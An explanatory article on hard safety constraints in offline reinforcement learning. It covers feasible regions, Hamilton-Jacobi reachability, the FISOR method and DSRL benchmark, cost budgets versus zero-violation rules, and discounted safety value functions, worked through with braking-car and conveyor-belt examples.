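# Hard safety constraints in offline reinforcement learning: feasible regions, reachability and barrier functions learned from logged data

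## Learning from logged data under a safety rule

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something, such as a robot or a car, from the consequences of actions. Normally the program tries actions itself and adjusts based on the outcomes. In offline reinforcement learning, it must produce a new controller using only a fixed log of what an earlier controller or human operator did. Safe offline reinforcement learning adds a rule that the new controller must obey once it runs.

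A soft safety constraint caps the expected total of violations over a run, so some may happen, while a hard constraint permits none at any time step. Methods for hard constraints use an idea from control theory. They learn from the logged data which states the controller can continue from without ever violating the constraint, then restrict the controller to actions that keep it in those states.

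### The basic terms, with a car as the example

Suppose a car drives straight at a wall. The *state* s is the information a controller needs to predict what comes next, here the distance d to the wall and the speed v. The *action* a is what the controller sets at each time step, here a braking deceleration between 0 and 2 m/s². The *dynamics* map a state and an action to the next state s′, or to probabilities for several possible next states. A *transition* is one logged step, consisting of the state, action, reward and next state. A *policy* π is the controller, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Running a policy from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, or episode.

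The *reward* r is a number that scores each step on the task, ignoring safety. For example, this car might get a higher reward the less it brakes. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Most algorithms discount this sum by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of its original value.

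A *value function* predicts return. V(s) is the expected return from state s under some policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. The two obey a recursion, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive in their tutorial:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · V(s′),

averaged over next states if there are several. For the best possible policy, V(s′) is the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′. Q-learning turns this into a training procedure. It takes a recorded transition, computes the right-hand side from its current estimates and moves Q(s, a) toward that number, the *target*. Modern versions store Q in a neural network, which returns a value for any state and action whatever, including pairs that never occurred in its training data. Much of the trouble described below comes from that convenience.

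### Safe now, but already too late

The car must not go through the wall. A *violation function* h encodes this kind of rule by giving each state a number, which is positive if the state breaks the rule and zero or negative otherwise. For the car, we can use h = −d.

When the car is 20 m from the wall and moving toward it at 10 m/s, h = −20, so the state satisfies the rule. But a car that brakes at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops, which is 100/4 = 25 m for a = 2 m/s². Even if the car brakes fully from this point, it hits the wall about 2.8 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s, and every state before the crash satisfies the rule. If the car starts 30 m away at the same speed, it has 5 m to spare and can coast for half a second before it must brake fully.

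A state is safe now if h is at most zero there, but it is *feasible* if some policy can keep h at or below zero forever after. The set of all feasible states is the *feasible region*. For the car, this region is v² ≤ 2ad with a at its maximum, which allows speeds up to about 8.9 m/s at 20 m. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), an earlier method for learning state-by-state safety, uses the same region to choose starting states in its own braking task.

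Feasibility can also refer to one particular policy. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy never leaves the safe states. A driver who never brakes harder than 1 m/s² needs at least 50 m to stop from 10 m/s. The start at 30 m is therefore infeasible for that driver, although harder braking could stop the car in time. When no policy is named, "feasible region" means the largest one, which the best available braking achieves.

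Controllers run into this trap even with a perfect model of the car. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulate emergency braking under model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first planned action and then plans again. With a five-step horizon and no extra condition on the last step, the controller holds its speed for too long because no violation falls within the plan. By the fourth step, the car is braking as hard as it can and a collision is unavoidable. A long enough horizon removes the problem. A learner that reacts only to actual violations has the same weakness as the short-horizon controller, because a violation occurs well after the last state from which it could have been prevented.

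### Values for actions that nobody took

Someone who knows the stopping-distance formula can calculate whether the car's state is feasible. An offline learner has only the log. The *behavior policy*, written π_β, is whatever chose the actions in the log, whether a person, an old controller or a mixture of several. An action is *supported* in a state if the behavior policy could have taken it there. Levine and colleagues give medicine as a case where learning from logged data is the only acceptable way to learn, because nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals hold long records of what physicians did and what followed.

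A new policy is useful only if it acts differently from the old one, so the learner has to estimate what would happen under behavior that the log does not directly show. Even pure imitation has this problem, because one mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state, where the error rate measured on the log no longer applies. Levine and colleagues cite a worst-case result for a policy that copies perfect demonstrations over H steps, with an error rate ε on states like those in the data. The number of mistakes can grow as H²ε, but only as Hε if the learner can collect corrections in the states it actually reaches. For H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, this means mistakes at practically every step without those corrections and about one mistake per episode with them.

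Value learning has a worse problem, because the target for a transition uses the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′, and the log has no outcome for most of those actions. States and actions unlike those in the log are *out-of-distribution*, and the network's values for them are extrapolations. Some of these estimates are too high and some too low, but taking the maximum selects the ones that are too high. The overestimates then enter the target and spread to the values of earlier states.

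*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed that a standard algorithm, DDPG, can fail when it learns only from data collected by another agent. The paper tested it on a simulated one-legged hopping robot with three sources of data: a million varied steps with a lot of random exploration, a million steps from a trained expert, and the growing memory of another DDPG agent that was still learning by interaction. In all three cases the agent without interaction did much worse than the one that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. In the third case both agents ran the same algorithm on identical data, so neither the algorithm nor the data explains the gap. An agent that interacts will sooner or later try an action it overrates, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline agent has no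 way to do this. The agent trained on expert data soon abandoned the expert's actions for others that it wrongly rated higher.

A safety value predicts the worst violation still to come, so the learner instead looks for the action with the *smallest* value, which favours errors that understate the danger. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) warn of severe underestimation for this reason in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. For example, a log might come from drivers who never braked harder than 1 m/s². At 20 m and 10 m/s, even full braking ends in a crash, but no logged transition shows this. The network can only extend the logged trend that harder braking makes the violation milder. If it extends the trend slightly too far, the predicted violation drops below zero and the learner counts the state as feasible, even though a crash is unavoidable.

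Most offline methods avoid this in one of three ways, according to *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving from offline to online training. They train the policy to stay close to the logged actions, restrict which actions may enter the target, or deliberately make the values of unfamiliar actions worse. Restricting the target matters most for learning a feasible region, but it can make the learned region too small. With the timid drivers' log, a method that uses only supported actions will treat 1 m/s² as the car's limit and classify the start at 30 m as infeasible. This errs on the side of caution, but it rules out road the car could have used.

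### The DSRL benchmark

Nearly all methods in this area report results on DSRL, a collection of more than 75,000 logged trajectories covering 38 tasks in three simulators. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) published it with *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

| Simulator | Tasks | Trajectories | Steps per episode | Highest episode cost in a task's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
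| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | about 52,000 | 500 or 1,000 | 100 to 400 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | about 15,000 | 100 to 500 | 40 to 200 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 50 to 85 |

The logged data record safety violations as a *cost*, a number at each step that is zero as long as the rule holds. In most Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a simulated point or car has to reach a goal, press buttons, push an object or drive in circles while avoiding hazards. In five others, a jointed robot has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym has similar running and circling tasks with shorter episodes. MetaDrive simulates road traffic, and a car incurs cost when it collides, leaves the road or speeds.

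Liu and colleagues made the logs by training known safe-learning algorithms on each task under many different cost thresholds, then thinning out near-duplicate trajectories. The logs contain a deliberate mixture of safe and unsafe behavior. They also include some lucky trajectories, because the starting layout in the goal tasks is random and occasionally leaves a clear path, so that even a reckless policy earns a high return at zero cost.

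Two numbers summarize a policy. The *normalized return* places its average return R between the lowest and highest returns on record for the task:

normalized return = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min).

The original formula multiplies this by 100, but published tables usually leave the factor out. Values below 0 and above 1 do occur. The *normalized cost* divides the average episode cost C by a chosen limit κ:

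normalized cost = (C + ε) / (κ + ε),

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when the limit is zero. DSRL calls a policy safe if its normalized cost is at most 1. The verdict therefore depends on κ. Liu and colleagues average over three limits per task, from 10 up to 80, while Zheng and colleagues use the stricter values of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. An average cost of 8 against a limit of 10 gives 0.8 and passes, even though such a policy may break the rule in every episode.

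The first results on the benchmark show why imitating the logged behavior does not solve the problem. On Safety-Gymnasium, a policy that imitated all trajectories reached an average normalized return of 0.46 at a normalized cost of 3.03. Imitating only the trajectories that met the limit lowered the cost to 0.75 and the return to 0.34. Methods that learned a cost value function did not reliably improve on this. CPQ, which penalizes unsafe and unfamiliar actions during Q-learning, reached a normalized cost of 12.51 on one button-pressing task, but on MetaDrive it incurred almost no cost and earned almost no reward. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to errors in the estimated cost. The policy faces little penalty for risk when the estimate is too low and becomes overcautious when it is too high.

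### From a log to a controller

The first step is to decide what counts as a violation and whether any are tolerable, and to express that as a number that can be computed from the log. The next is to learn the feasible region from the logged transitions without relying on actions the log does not support. The designer then uses this region to build either a policy, trained to earn reward while staying inside it, or a *safety filter*, a runtime layer that passes another controller's action if it classifies it as safe and replaces it otherwise. Before testing the result, the designer must consider what the log leaves out, because a region learned from timid drivers or from drivers who never came near the wall may be wrong near the wall, where accuracy matters.

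Most current offline work on hard constraints starts from FISOR (Feasibility-guided Safe Offline RL), which Zheng and colleagues introduced. Earlier offline methods trained the reward values, cost values and policy together, so a small error in one could disrupt the others. FISOR separately learns the feasible region, which actions earn reward, and a diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. In feasible states the policy favors high-reward actions among those that keep the state feasible, and in infeasible states it favors the actions that most reduce the violation. FISOR kept the normalized cost below 1 on all 26 DSRL tasks tested, which none of the six comparison methods did. In a further test with half and then a tenth of the data, it still met the limits, though Zheng and colleagues report that safety weakened slightly.

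Later methods have changed each part of FISOR. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) replaces the zero-violation rule with one that ties reachability to a cost budget. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) learns the feasible region as a series of yes-or-no classifications and uses the result to check actions at deployment. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) learns safety values as FISOR does but replaces the diffusion policy with a model that generates an action in a single pass. *V-OCBF* (2025) learns a safety filter from the log, along with the dynamics model the filter needs to correct an action.

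## Choosing between a cost budget and a zero-violation rule

Whoever trains the controller must first choose its safety constraint, which determines both the training problem and which policies count as safe. Most published methods limit the expected total cost of an episode, while FISOR and its successors mostly forbid violations altogether.

### A budget on expected cost

The standard model for a budget is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It has the states, actions, rewards and dynamics introduced above, plus a cost c(s) for each state and a limit l on the expected total:

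maximize E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c(s_t)] ≤ l.

E is the average over episodes. Where a violation function h exists, the cost is usually the size of the violation, c(s) = max(h(s), 0). Offline methods add a condition that keeps the policy close to the behavior policy π_β.

Many algorithms turn the limit into a price. The *Lagrangian* form of the problem is

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: V_r − λ · (V_c − l),

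where V_r and V_c are the policy's expected discounted reward and cost, and the *multiplier* λ is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price, upward if the policy's cost exceeds l and downward if it is below. For a fixed price, r − λc is just another reward, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason for the popularity of budgets. Five of the six offline algorithms in their table of representative work use one.

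Offline training adjusts the multiplier λ using an estimate of V_c, because nobody runs the policy to count its violations. λ falls toward zero if the estimate is too low and keeps rising if the estimate stays above the limit.

### What each rule lets through

A hard constraint replaces the expected total with a condition on every state:

h(s_t) ≤ 0 for all t.

Suppose each violating step costs 1, without discounting, and the budget allows an average cost of 10 per episode. One policy completes nine episodes without a violation and commits 100 violations in the tenth. Another commits ten violations in every episode. Both policies meet the budget, but neither meets the hard constraint. Two intermediate rules distinguish them. A cap on the cost of each episode rejects the first policy, and a cap on the probability of any violation rejects the second.

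| Requirement | Condition | Nine clean episodes, one with 100 violations | Ten violations in every episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected budget | E[Σ c(s_t)] ≤ 10 | passes | passes |
| Budget for every episode | Σ c(s_t) ≤ 10 with probability 1 | fails | passes |
| Probability of any violation | P(h(s_t) > 0 for some t) ≤ 0.1 | passes | fails |
| Zero violation | h(s_t) ≤ 0 for all t | fails | fails |

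Discounting loosens a budget further. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 has a weight of only about 0.05, although it does as much damage as one at the start.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a cap on the damage in each episode. In its smallest example, going left earns reward, causes one unit of damage and leaves the state unchanged, while going right ends the episode. If the cap is Δ units, the best policy goes left Δ times and then right. A policy that depends only on the state cannot do this, because the state never changes, so its only safe option is to go right at once. Under a limit of 10 on *expected* damage, such a policy can go left with probability 10/11 each time. Its damage then averages 10, but exceeds 10 in about 35 percent of episodes and 20 in about 14 percent.

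Castellano and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the state. This turns the cap on total cost into a requirement that the remaining budget never fall below zero at any step. *Saute RL* (2022) also augments the state to meet a budget with probability 1. A zero-violation rule is the special case where the budget Δ is 0.

A budget on the expected number of violations also caps the probability of a violation, but only loosely. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violating steps, since an episode with a violation adds at least one to the count. A budget of 0.01 expected violations therefore guarantees that at most 1 percent of episodes contain one, while a budget of 10 gives no useful bound. Even the 0.01 budget can be much stricter than a 1 percent cap requires. If violations come in runs of 100 steps, a policy that fails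 in 1 percent of episodes has an expected count of 1. To meet the 0.01 budget, it may fail in only one episode in 10,000.

Averaging over time steps causes a similar problem. A controller that obeys the rule at 99 percent of steps on average can still break it ten times in every 1,000-step episode. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a probability constraint with an average over time steps and shows that meeting the average is necessary but not sufficient for meeting the original constraint. Tightening the limit enough restores the guarantee up to a chosen time horizon. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a well-chosen cumulative constraint can imply the probabilistic one, although the two are not equivalent.

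### What a budget costs

A cost budget requires a limit, and the right limit differs between tasks. Zheng and colleagues trained budget methods with three limits in each of three environments. Most of the methods were highly sensitive to the limit, and in some cases a smaller limit led to a higher final cost. This would not happen with an exact solution, because tightening the limit only removes policies whose cost exceeds it. The increase must therefore come from errors in training. FISOR has no cost limit to tune and used one set of hyperparameters throughout. Three environments are a small sample, but they show that lowering the limit does not reliably make a policy safer.

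The log is little help in choosing a cost limit. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out that few logged trajectories have a total cost close to the limit, and that high returns may occur at lower costs. The designer has to guess which combinations of return and cost the data can support.

If a budget is turned into a hard constraint by setting its limit l to zero, the multiplier can rise but nothing pushes it back down, because V_c is never negative. Any estimate of V_c slightly above zero raises the multiplier. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried a zero limit with PPO-Lagrangian, a common online budget method, and it committed few violations but earned almost no reward. Zheng and colleagues add that a network with approximation errors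 will rarely output exactly zero, so a test for V_c = 0 rejects safe states. The safety value V_h can be well below zero in a safe state, which leaves a margin for error.

### What a zero-violation rule costs

A hard rule usually lowers the return because it leaves fewer policies to choose from. In the DSRL results of Zheng and colleagues, at least one budget method met the cost limit and had a higher return than FISOR on six of the 26 tasks. On a running task with a simulated drone, the budget method CDT had a normalized return of 0.58 and FISOR had 0.30, and CDT's cost was also lower. But CDT exceeded the cost limit on many other tasks, and a designer would not know beforehand which tasks it would work on.

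Training for zero violations does not guarantee zero violations. FISOR's reported cost was 0.00 on seven of the 26 tasks. On the harder of two tasks in which a car pushes an object, FISOR's normalized cost of 0.89 corresponds to an average cost of about 9 per episode.

A hard rule also has no solution from an infeasible start, such as the car's at 20 m and 10 m/s, which is why FISOR needs its separate objective for infeasible states. A budget can allow for such starts. If 5 percent of starts lead to an unavoidable crash and each crash has a cost of 1, the expected cost cannot fall below 0.05, but a policy may still meet a limit above that.

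Budgets can be impossible to meet as well. *Beyond Hard Constraints* reports an example in a grid world where the agent sometimes moves in the wrong direction. When this happened too often, no policy stayed within the budget and the exact solver returned no answer.

### Why randomness is hard on a hard rule

The safety value V_h is the worst value of h along the future trajectory, which assumes that only one trajectory is possible. If the policy or the dynamics are random, many trajectories are possible and V_h is no longer well defined, as the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The natural replacement is to require safety with probability 1, but this can make the feasible region much smaller.

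If the car's brakes, fully applied, can slow it at anywhere between 1.6 and 2 m/s², it may need up to 31.25 m to stop from 10 m/s. The start at 30 m then becomes infeasible, even though the car would often stop in time.

Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise added to the state at every step, can leave no feasible state. If the chance of a violation is one in 10,000 per step, about 9.5 percent of 1,000-step episodes contain a violation, and almost every run of 100,000 steps does. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) and *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) both conclude that, with unbounded noise, the probability of eventually entering an unsafe region is 1, and both calculate safety probabilities over a finite horizon instead.

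A zero-violation rule is easier to satisfy when noise is bounded. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) considers a system with continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and random disturbances that can take any value within known bounds. It proves that some state has a positive probability of staying safe forever exactly when the safe set contains a *robust invariant set*, a group of states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. If no such set exists, the system will eventually leave the safe set with probability 1, wherever it starts.

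Most offline methods for hard constraints rely on deterministic transitions at some point. Wang and Zhang define their safety value as the probability of ever violating the rule, and they count a state as viable only if that probability can be zero. But their proof that the method recovers the viable states from logged data assumes deterministic transitions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that disturbances and probabilistic constraints can be difficult for their method, FISOR.

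Ganai and colleagues work with the probability directly. Their method, RESPO (Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization), estimates φ(s), the probability that a policy starting in s will violate the rule at some point. It obeys the recursion

φ(s) = 1 if s violates the rule, and otherwise the average of φ(s′) over the possible next states.

For example, a safe state might lead with probability 0.9 to a state with φ = 0 and with probability 0.1 to a state with φ = 0.5. Its own φ is then 0.05, so a yes-or-no test would classify it as infeasible. Ganai and colleagues consider this too conservative, because noise leaves a large share of states with some risk even under the best policy.

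RESPO uses the probability φ* under a safest policy to weigh reward against cost. It maximizes the average over starting states of

V_r(s) · (1 − φ*(s)) − V_c(s) · φ*(s),

and also requires V_c(s) = 0 with probability 1 − φ*(s). Where a violation is unlikely, reward dominates the objective. Where one is almost unavoidable, the policy mainly reduces total cost. RESPO uses V_c here because V_h does not improve when a policy eliminates every violation except the worst one.

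The network that estimates φ* needs a discount factor slightly below 1 for its training to converge, but the discount makes it underestimate distant dangers.

Ganai and colleagues prove that RESPO converges to a locally optimal policy for finite problems with suitable learning rates. In their simulations, it generally earned the most reward among the safety methods while keeping violations low. On a button-pressing task, an earlier reachability method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. But RESPO learns by interacting with its environment. An offline learner would have to estimate φ from a fixed log, where a rare violation may never appear.

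### When harm adds up

A budget is the correct description for harms that matter only in total. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. Wear on a machine and a worker's exposure to radiation accumulate in the same way. The budget should often apply to each episode rather than to the average across episodes, because a car whose average consumption equals its battery capacity may run out on half its trips.

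A budget also suits rules that operators often break without much harm. *Beyond Hard Constraints* trains on ship tracks from the Singapore Strait, where the recorded ships had a close-quarters rate of 0.3. A ban on coming that close would exclude much of the ordinary traffic in the log.

One controller can have both kinds of rule. Ganai and colleagues simulated two drones that had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. Avoiding the walls and staying more than 0.5 m apart were hard constraints, while staying within 0.8 m of each other for communication was a soft one. With RESPO, the drones never hit a wall and usually stayed more than 0.5 m apart. They broke the soft constraint midway, when one drone had to wait for the other to pass.

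### Matching the rule to the task

The choice depends mainly on how much harm a single violation can do. A cost budget limits an average over episodes, which is the wrong measure if one violation can kill a patient or destroy the robot. When harm grows in proportion to the number of violations, the budget measures it correctly, and a zero-violation rule lowers return for little benefit.

A hard rule also requires disturbances small enough to leave a useful feasible region. With larger or unbounded noise, stating a time horizon and an acceptable probability of violation is more honest. For example, allowing a violation in one of every 1,000 episodes, each 1,000 steps long, means a risk of roughly one in a million per step.

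The violation signal has to be reliable too. If a faulty sensor wrongly reports a violation at 0.1 percent of steps, independently at each step, it adds only 1 to the expected cost of a 1,000-step episode. Under a zero-violation rule, the same sensor would make about 63 percent of safe episodes count as failures. A graded signal, such as the distance to the wall, is also more useful than a yes-or-no flag, because it shows how close a safe state is to a violation. The DSRL logs record only a cost, so Zheng and colleagues set h = −1 for every safe state and h = 25 for every unsafe one.

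Finally, the designer should estimate how many starts are infeasible. If many are, either the controller has to take over earlier, say at 30 m from the wall instead of 20 m, or the designer has to accept a budget at least as large as the cost those starts make unavoidable.

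## What the safety value function computes

The braking car has a simple formula for its feasible region, but most systems do not. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, finds the region for general dynamics by giving every state a *safety value*. This is the worst value of h that lies ahead if the controller acts as safely as it can from that state on. For deterministic dynamics, Zheng and colleagues write it as

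V_h*(s) = min over policies π of max over times t of h(s_t), with s_0 = s.

Q_h*(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a and the safest policy takes over afterwards.

V_h*(s) ≤ 0 holds exactly when some policy avoids every violation from s onward. If the safety value is at most zero, the policy that achieves it never meets an h above zero. Conversely, if some policy keeps h at or below zero forever, its worst value is at most zero, and the minimum over all policies cannot be higher. (The first half assumes that a best policy exists, which is always true with finitely many states and actions.)

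This proof uses only the sign of h, so two violation functions that agree on which states break the rule have the same feasible region. Differences in their magnitudes affect only the margin. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as encoding a yes-or-no question in a number, so that one can answer it with methods for optimizing numbers.

The safety value obeys a recursion much like the one for returns. The worst value from s onward is either h(s) itself or the worst value met from the next state s′ onward. The action cannot change h(s), so it matters only for the second:

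V_h(s) = max{h(s), min over a of V_h(s′)}

Q_h(s, a) = max{h(s), V_h(s′)}.

### A conveyor belt with one way off

Suppose a robot rides a conveyor belt toward a pit, moving one position per step from the start to the middle, then to the edge, then into the pit. It can step off only in the middle, onto a platform where it stays permanently. To compute the safety value, we set V = h in every state, then repeatedly apply the recursion to all states simultaneously.

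| State | Possible next states | h | V after one sweep | V after two sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | middle | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| Middle | edge or platform | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| Edge | pit | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Pit | pit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Platform | platform | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A third sweep changes no values. The edge satisfies the rule but has a safety value of 2, because its only successor is the pit. In the middle, Q_h is 2 for staying on the belt and −2 for stepping off, so a policy restricted to actions with Q_h ≤ 0 must step off there. The start has a value of −2 instead of −4 because the safest route ends on the platform, where h is −2.

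After k sweeps, V is the worst value of h over the next k steps under the policy that is safest over those steps. If we remove the platform, the pit's value of 2 moves back one state per sweep and reaches the start on the third sweep.

### The safety value of the braking car

For the car, h = −d, and the safest policy is to brake at 2 m/s² until the car stops. This takes v²/4 meters, so the car ends up d − v²/4 meters from the wall and

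V_h*(d, v) = v²/4 − d.

At 10 m/s, the value is −5 at 30 m, where the car can stop with 5 m to spare, and +5 at 20 m, where the car needs another 5 m to stop.

With time steps of one second, Q_h shows how much each braking choice at 30 m costs:

| Deceleration for the next second | Distance and speed afterwards | Q_h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (coasting) | 20 m, 10 m/s | +5 |
| 1 m/s² | 20.5 m, 9 m/s | −0.25 |
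| 2 m/s² | 21 m, 8 m/s | −5 |

Any deceleration of at least about 0.95 m/s² keeps the car feasible for that second, so a controller can brake gently at first as long as it brakes harder later.

### From viability theory to grid solvers

The feasible region is the *viability kernel* of viability theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how systems can stay within constraints. In 1994, Patrick Saint-Pierre published an algorithm that approximates the kernel with sets instead of values. It starts with all states that satisfy the rule, removes those from which every action leads out of the set, and repeats the removal on the remaining set. On the conveyor belt, the first round removes the edge and the second removes nothing. Wang and Zhang, who build on this algorithm, prove that the shrinking sets converge to the kernel if the dynamics are continuous, the set of allowed states is closed,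 and the set of actions is closed and bounded. Under these conditions, the kernel is the largest set of allowed states in which a controller can stay forever.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works in continuous time. Let V(x, τ) be the safety value of state x over the next τ seconds. It starts at V(x, 0) = h(x) and changes according to

∂V/∂τ = max{0, min over a of ∇V · f(x, a)}.

Here f(x, a) is the rate at which the state changes under action a, and ∇V is the slope of V. Their product is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The maximum with zero is needed because a longer horizon cannot improve the worst value. For the car, V = v²/4 − d changes at a rate of v(1 − a/2). Full braking makes this rate zero, so V no longer changes as the horizon grows. Coasting at 10 m/s raises V by 10 per second.

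The same equation handles bounded disturbances if we treat them as an opponent. The controller chooses the action that minimizes the safety value's rate of change, and the disturbance then chooses the response that maximizes it. Bansal and colleagues let the disturbance react to the controller's current choice so that the guarantee covers the worst case. If full braking may slow the car by as little as 1.6 m/s², the safety value at 30 m and 10 m/s rises from −5 to +1.25.

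Solvers usually store V at every cell of a grid over the state space and step through the equation numerically. This works well for small systems. Wang and Zhang check their learned regions for a Dubins car, which drives at constant speed and can only steer, against a solution computed on a grid of 91 × 91 × 40 cells. The grid has about 331,000 cells for three state variables, two for position and one for heading.

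The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 cells per dimension, a grid over three variables has a million cells and a grid over six has 10¹², which take up 4 terabytes at 32 bits per cell. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) puts the practical limit at about five variables.

Faster hardware has made computation on small grids very quick. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solves a four-dimensional pursuit problem with 31⁴ cells, or about 920,000, in 16 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card, which is fast enough for a robot to recompute its safe region as it moves. But adding two more variables at the same resolution would multiply the number of cells by 961. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to avoid computing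 on the full grid, such as splitting a system into smaller parts, but these depend on the dynamics having a suitable structure. They also require the dynamics f, which an offline learner does not have.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) showed in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* how to learn the safety value from sampled transitions. They compared the results of Q-learning with analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

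Networks make this possible with some loss of accuracy. Hsu and colleagues trained networks on a related problem, in which a system must reach a target without violating a constraint on the way. They counted a false success when the network predicted success from a state but the learned policy failed. The false-success rate was 6.6 and 7.9 percent for two versions of the Dubins car, and 20 percent for a simulated lunar lander with six state variables. These networks learned by interacting with a simulator, so the errors were not caused by gaps in logged data.

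### Why learning needs a discount

The plain recursion is a poor training target because it has many solutions. On the conveyor belt, any constant value of 2 or more satisfies it. For example, if the value is 5 in every state, max{h, 5} is also 5 everywhere. *V-OCBF* gives the same example with the sign reversed, because it learns a barrier function.

All of these false solutions are too cautious. Suppose V satisfies the recursion and the controller always takes the action that leads to the lowest V. Then V never rises along the trajectory and is never below h, so V(s) is at least as large as every value of h along it. V(s) therefore cannot be below V_h*(s), so the safety value is the smallest solution.

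When the values are stored in a table and start from V = h, they increase to the smallest solution, as in the conveyor belt example. A network starts from arbitrary values and makes errors during training, and the plain recursion may never correct them. For example, if the network assigns +1 to the platform, where the robot stays forever, the next target is max{−2, +1}, which is +1 again.

Fisac and colleagues fixed this with a discount factor γ just below 1:

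V_h(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), min over a of V_h(s′)}.

This update is a *contraction*, meaning that it shrinks the largest gap between any two value functions by a fixed factor. If two estimates of V_h(s′) differ by at most δ, taking the minimum over actions and the maximum with h(s) cannot widen the gap, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γδ. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same solution from any starting point. With γ = 0.9, the platform's wrong value of +1 falls to 0.7, then 0.43, and approaches −2. Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, it ends now and only the current h counts.

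Discounting also introduces an error. The new update replaces part of the maximum with h(s), which is never larger than the maximum, so the discounted value is never above V_h*. An exact discounted solution can therefore classify an infeasible state as feasible, but it cannot classify a feasible state as infeasible. Trained networks add errors that can go in either direction.

How far ahead the discounted value detects danger depends on the sizes in h. Suppose h is −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones, as in FISOR, and the safest policy can only delay the first violation by n steps. The discounted value is then

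−1 + 26γ^n.

With γ = 0.99, this is positive for violations up to 324 steps ahead, while later ones look avoidable. If unsafe states had h = 1 instead of 25, the limit would be only 68 steps. FISOR's larger value is therefore useful, even though it doesn't change the exact feasible region.

As γ approaches 1, the discounted value converges to V_h* rather than to one of the false solutions. But a high γ slows the contraction. At γ = 0.99, an error takes about 69 sweeps to halve. Hsu and colleagues found that training was extremely slow when they started with γ this high, so in some experiments they raised it gradually toward 1.

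Other kinds of discounting are possible. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, also obtain a contraction, but its solution only approximates the original region. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, keep the sign exact by multiplying each future value by a discount. In the notation used here, the recursion becomes

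V(s) = max{h(s), γ · min over a of V(s′)}.

Discounting multiplies h by a positive number, which never changes its sign, so a violation counts as one however far ahead it is. However, the discounted values of h shrink toward zero along a safe trajectory, and over an infinite horizon every feasible state has a value of exactly zero. Wang and Zhang point out that such small margins make the classification sensitive to network errors.

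### Why use a maximum instead of a sum

A summed cost can describe the same feasible region, since the lowest achievable total cost V_c* is zero exactly where V_h* is at most zero. But V_c* is never negative, so it lacks the safety value's margin for network error. At 10 m/s, the car has V_c* = 0 both at 30 m and at 300 m, where its safety values are −5 and −275. An error of +0.1 would make both states look infeasible under V_c* but would not change the sign of either safety value.

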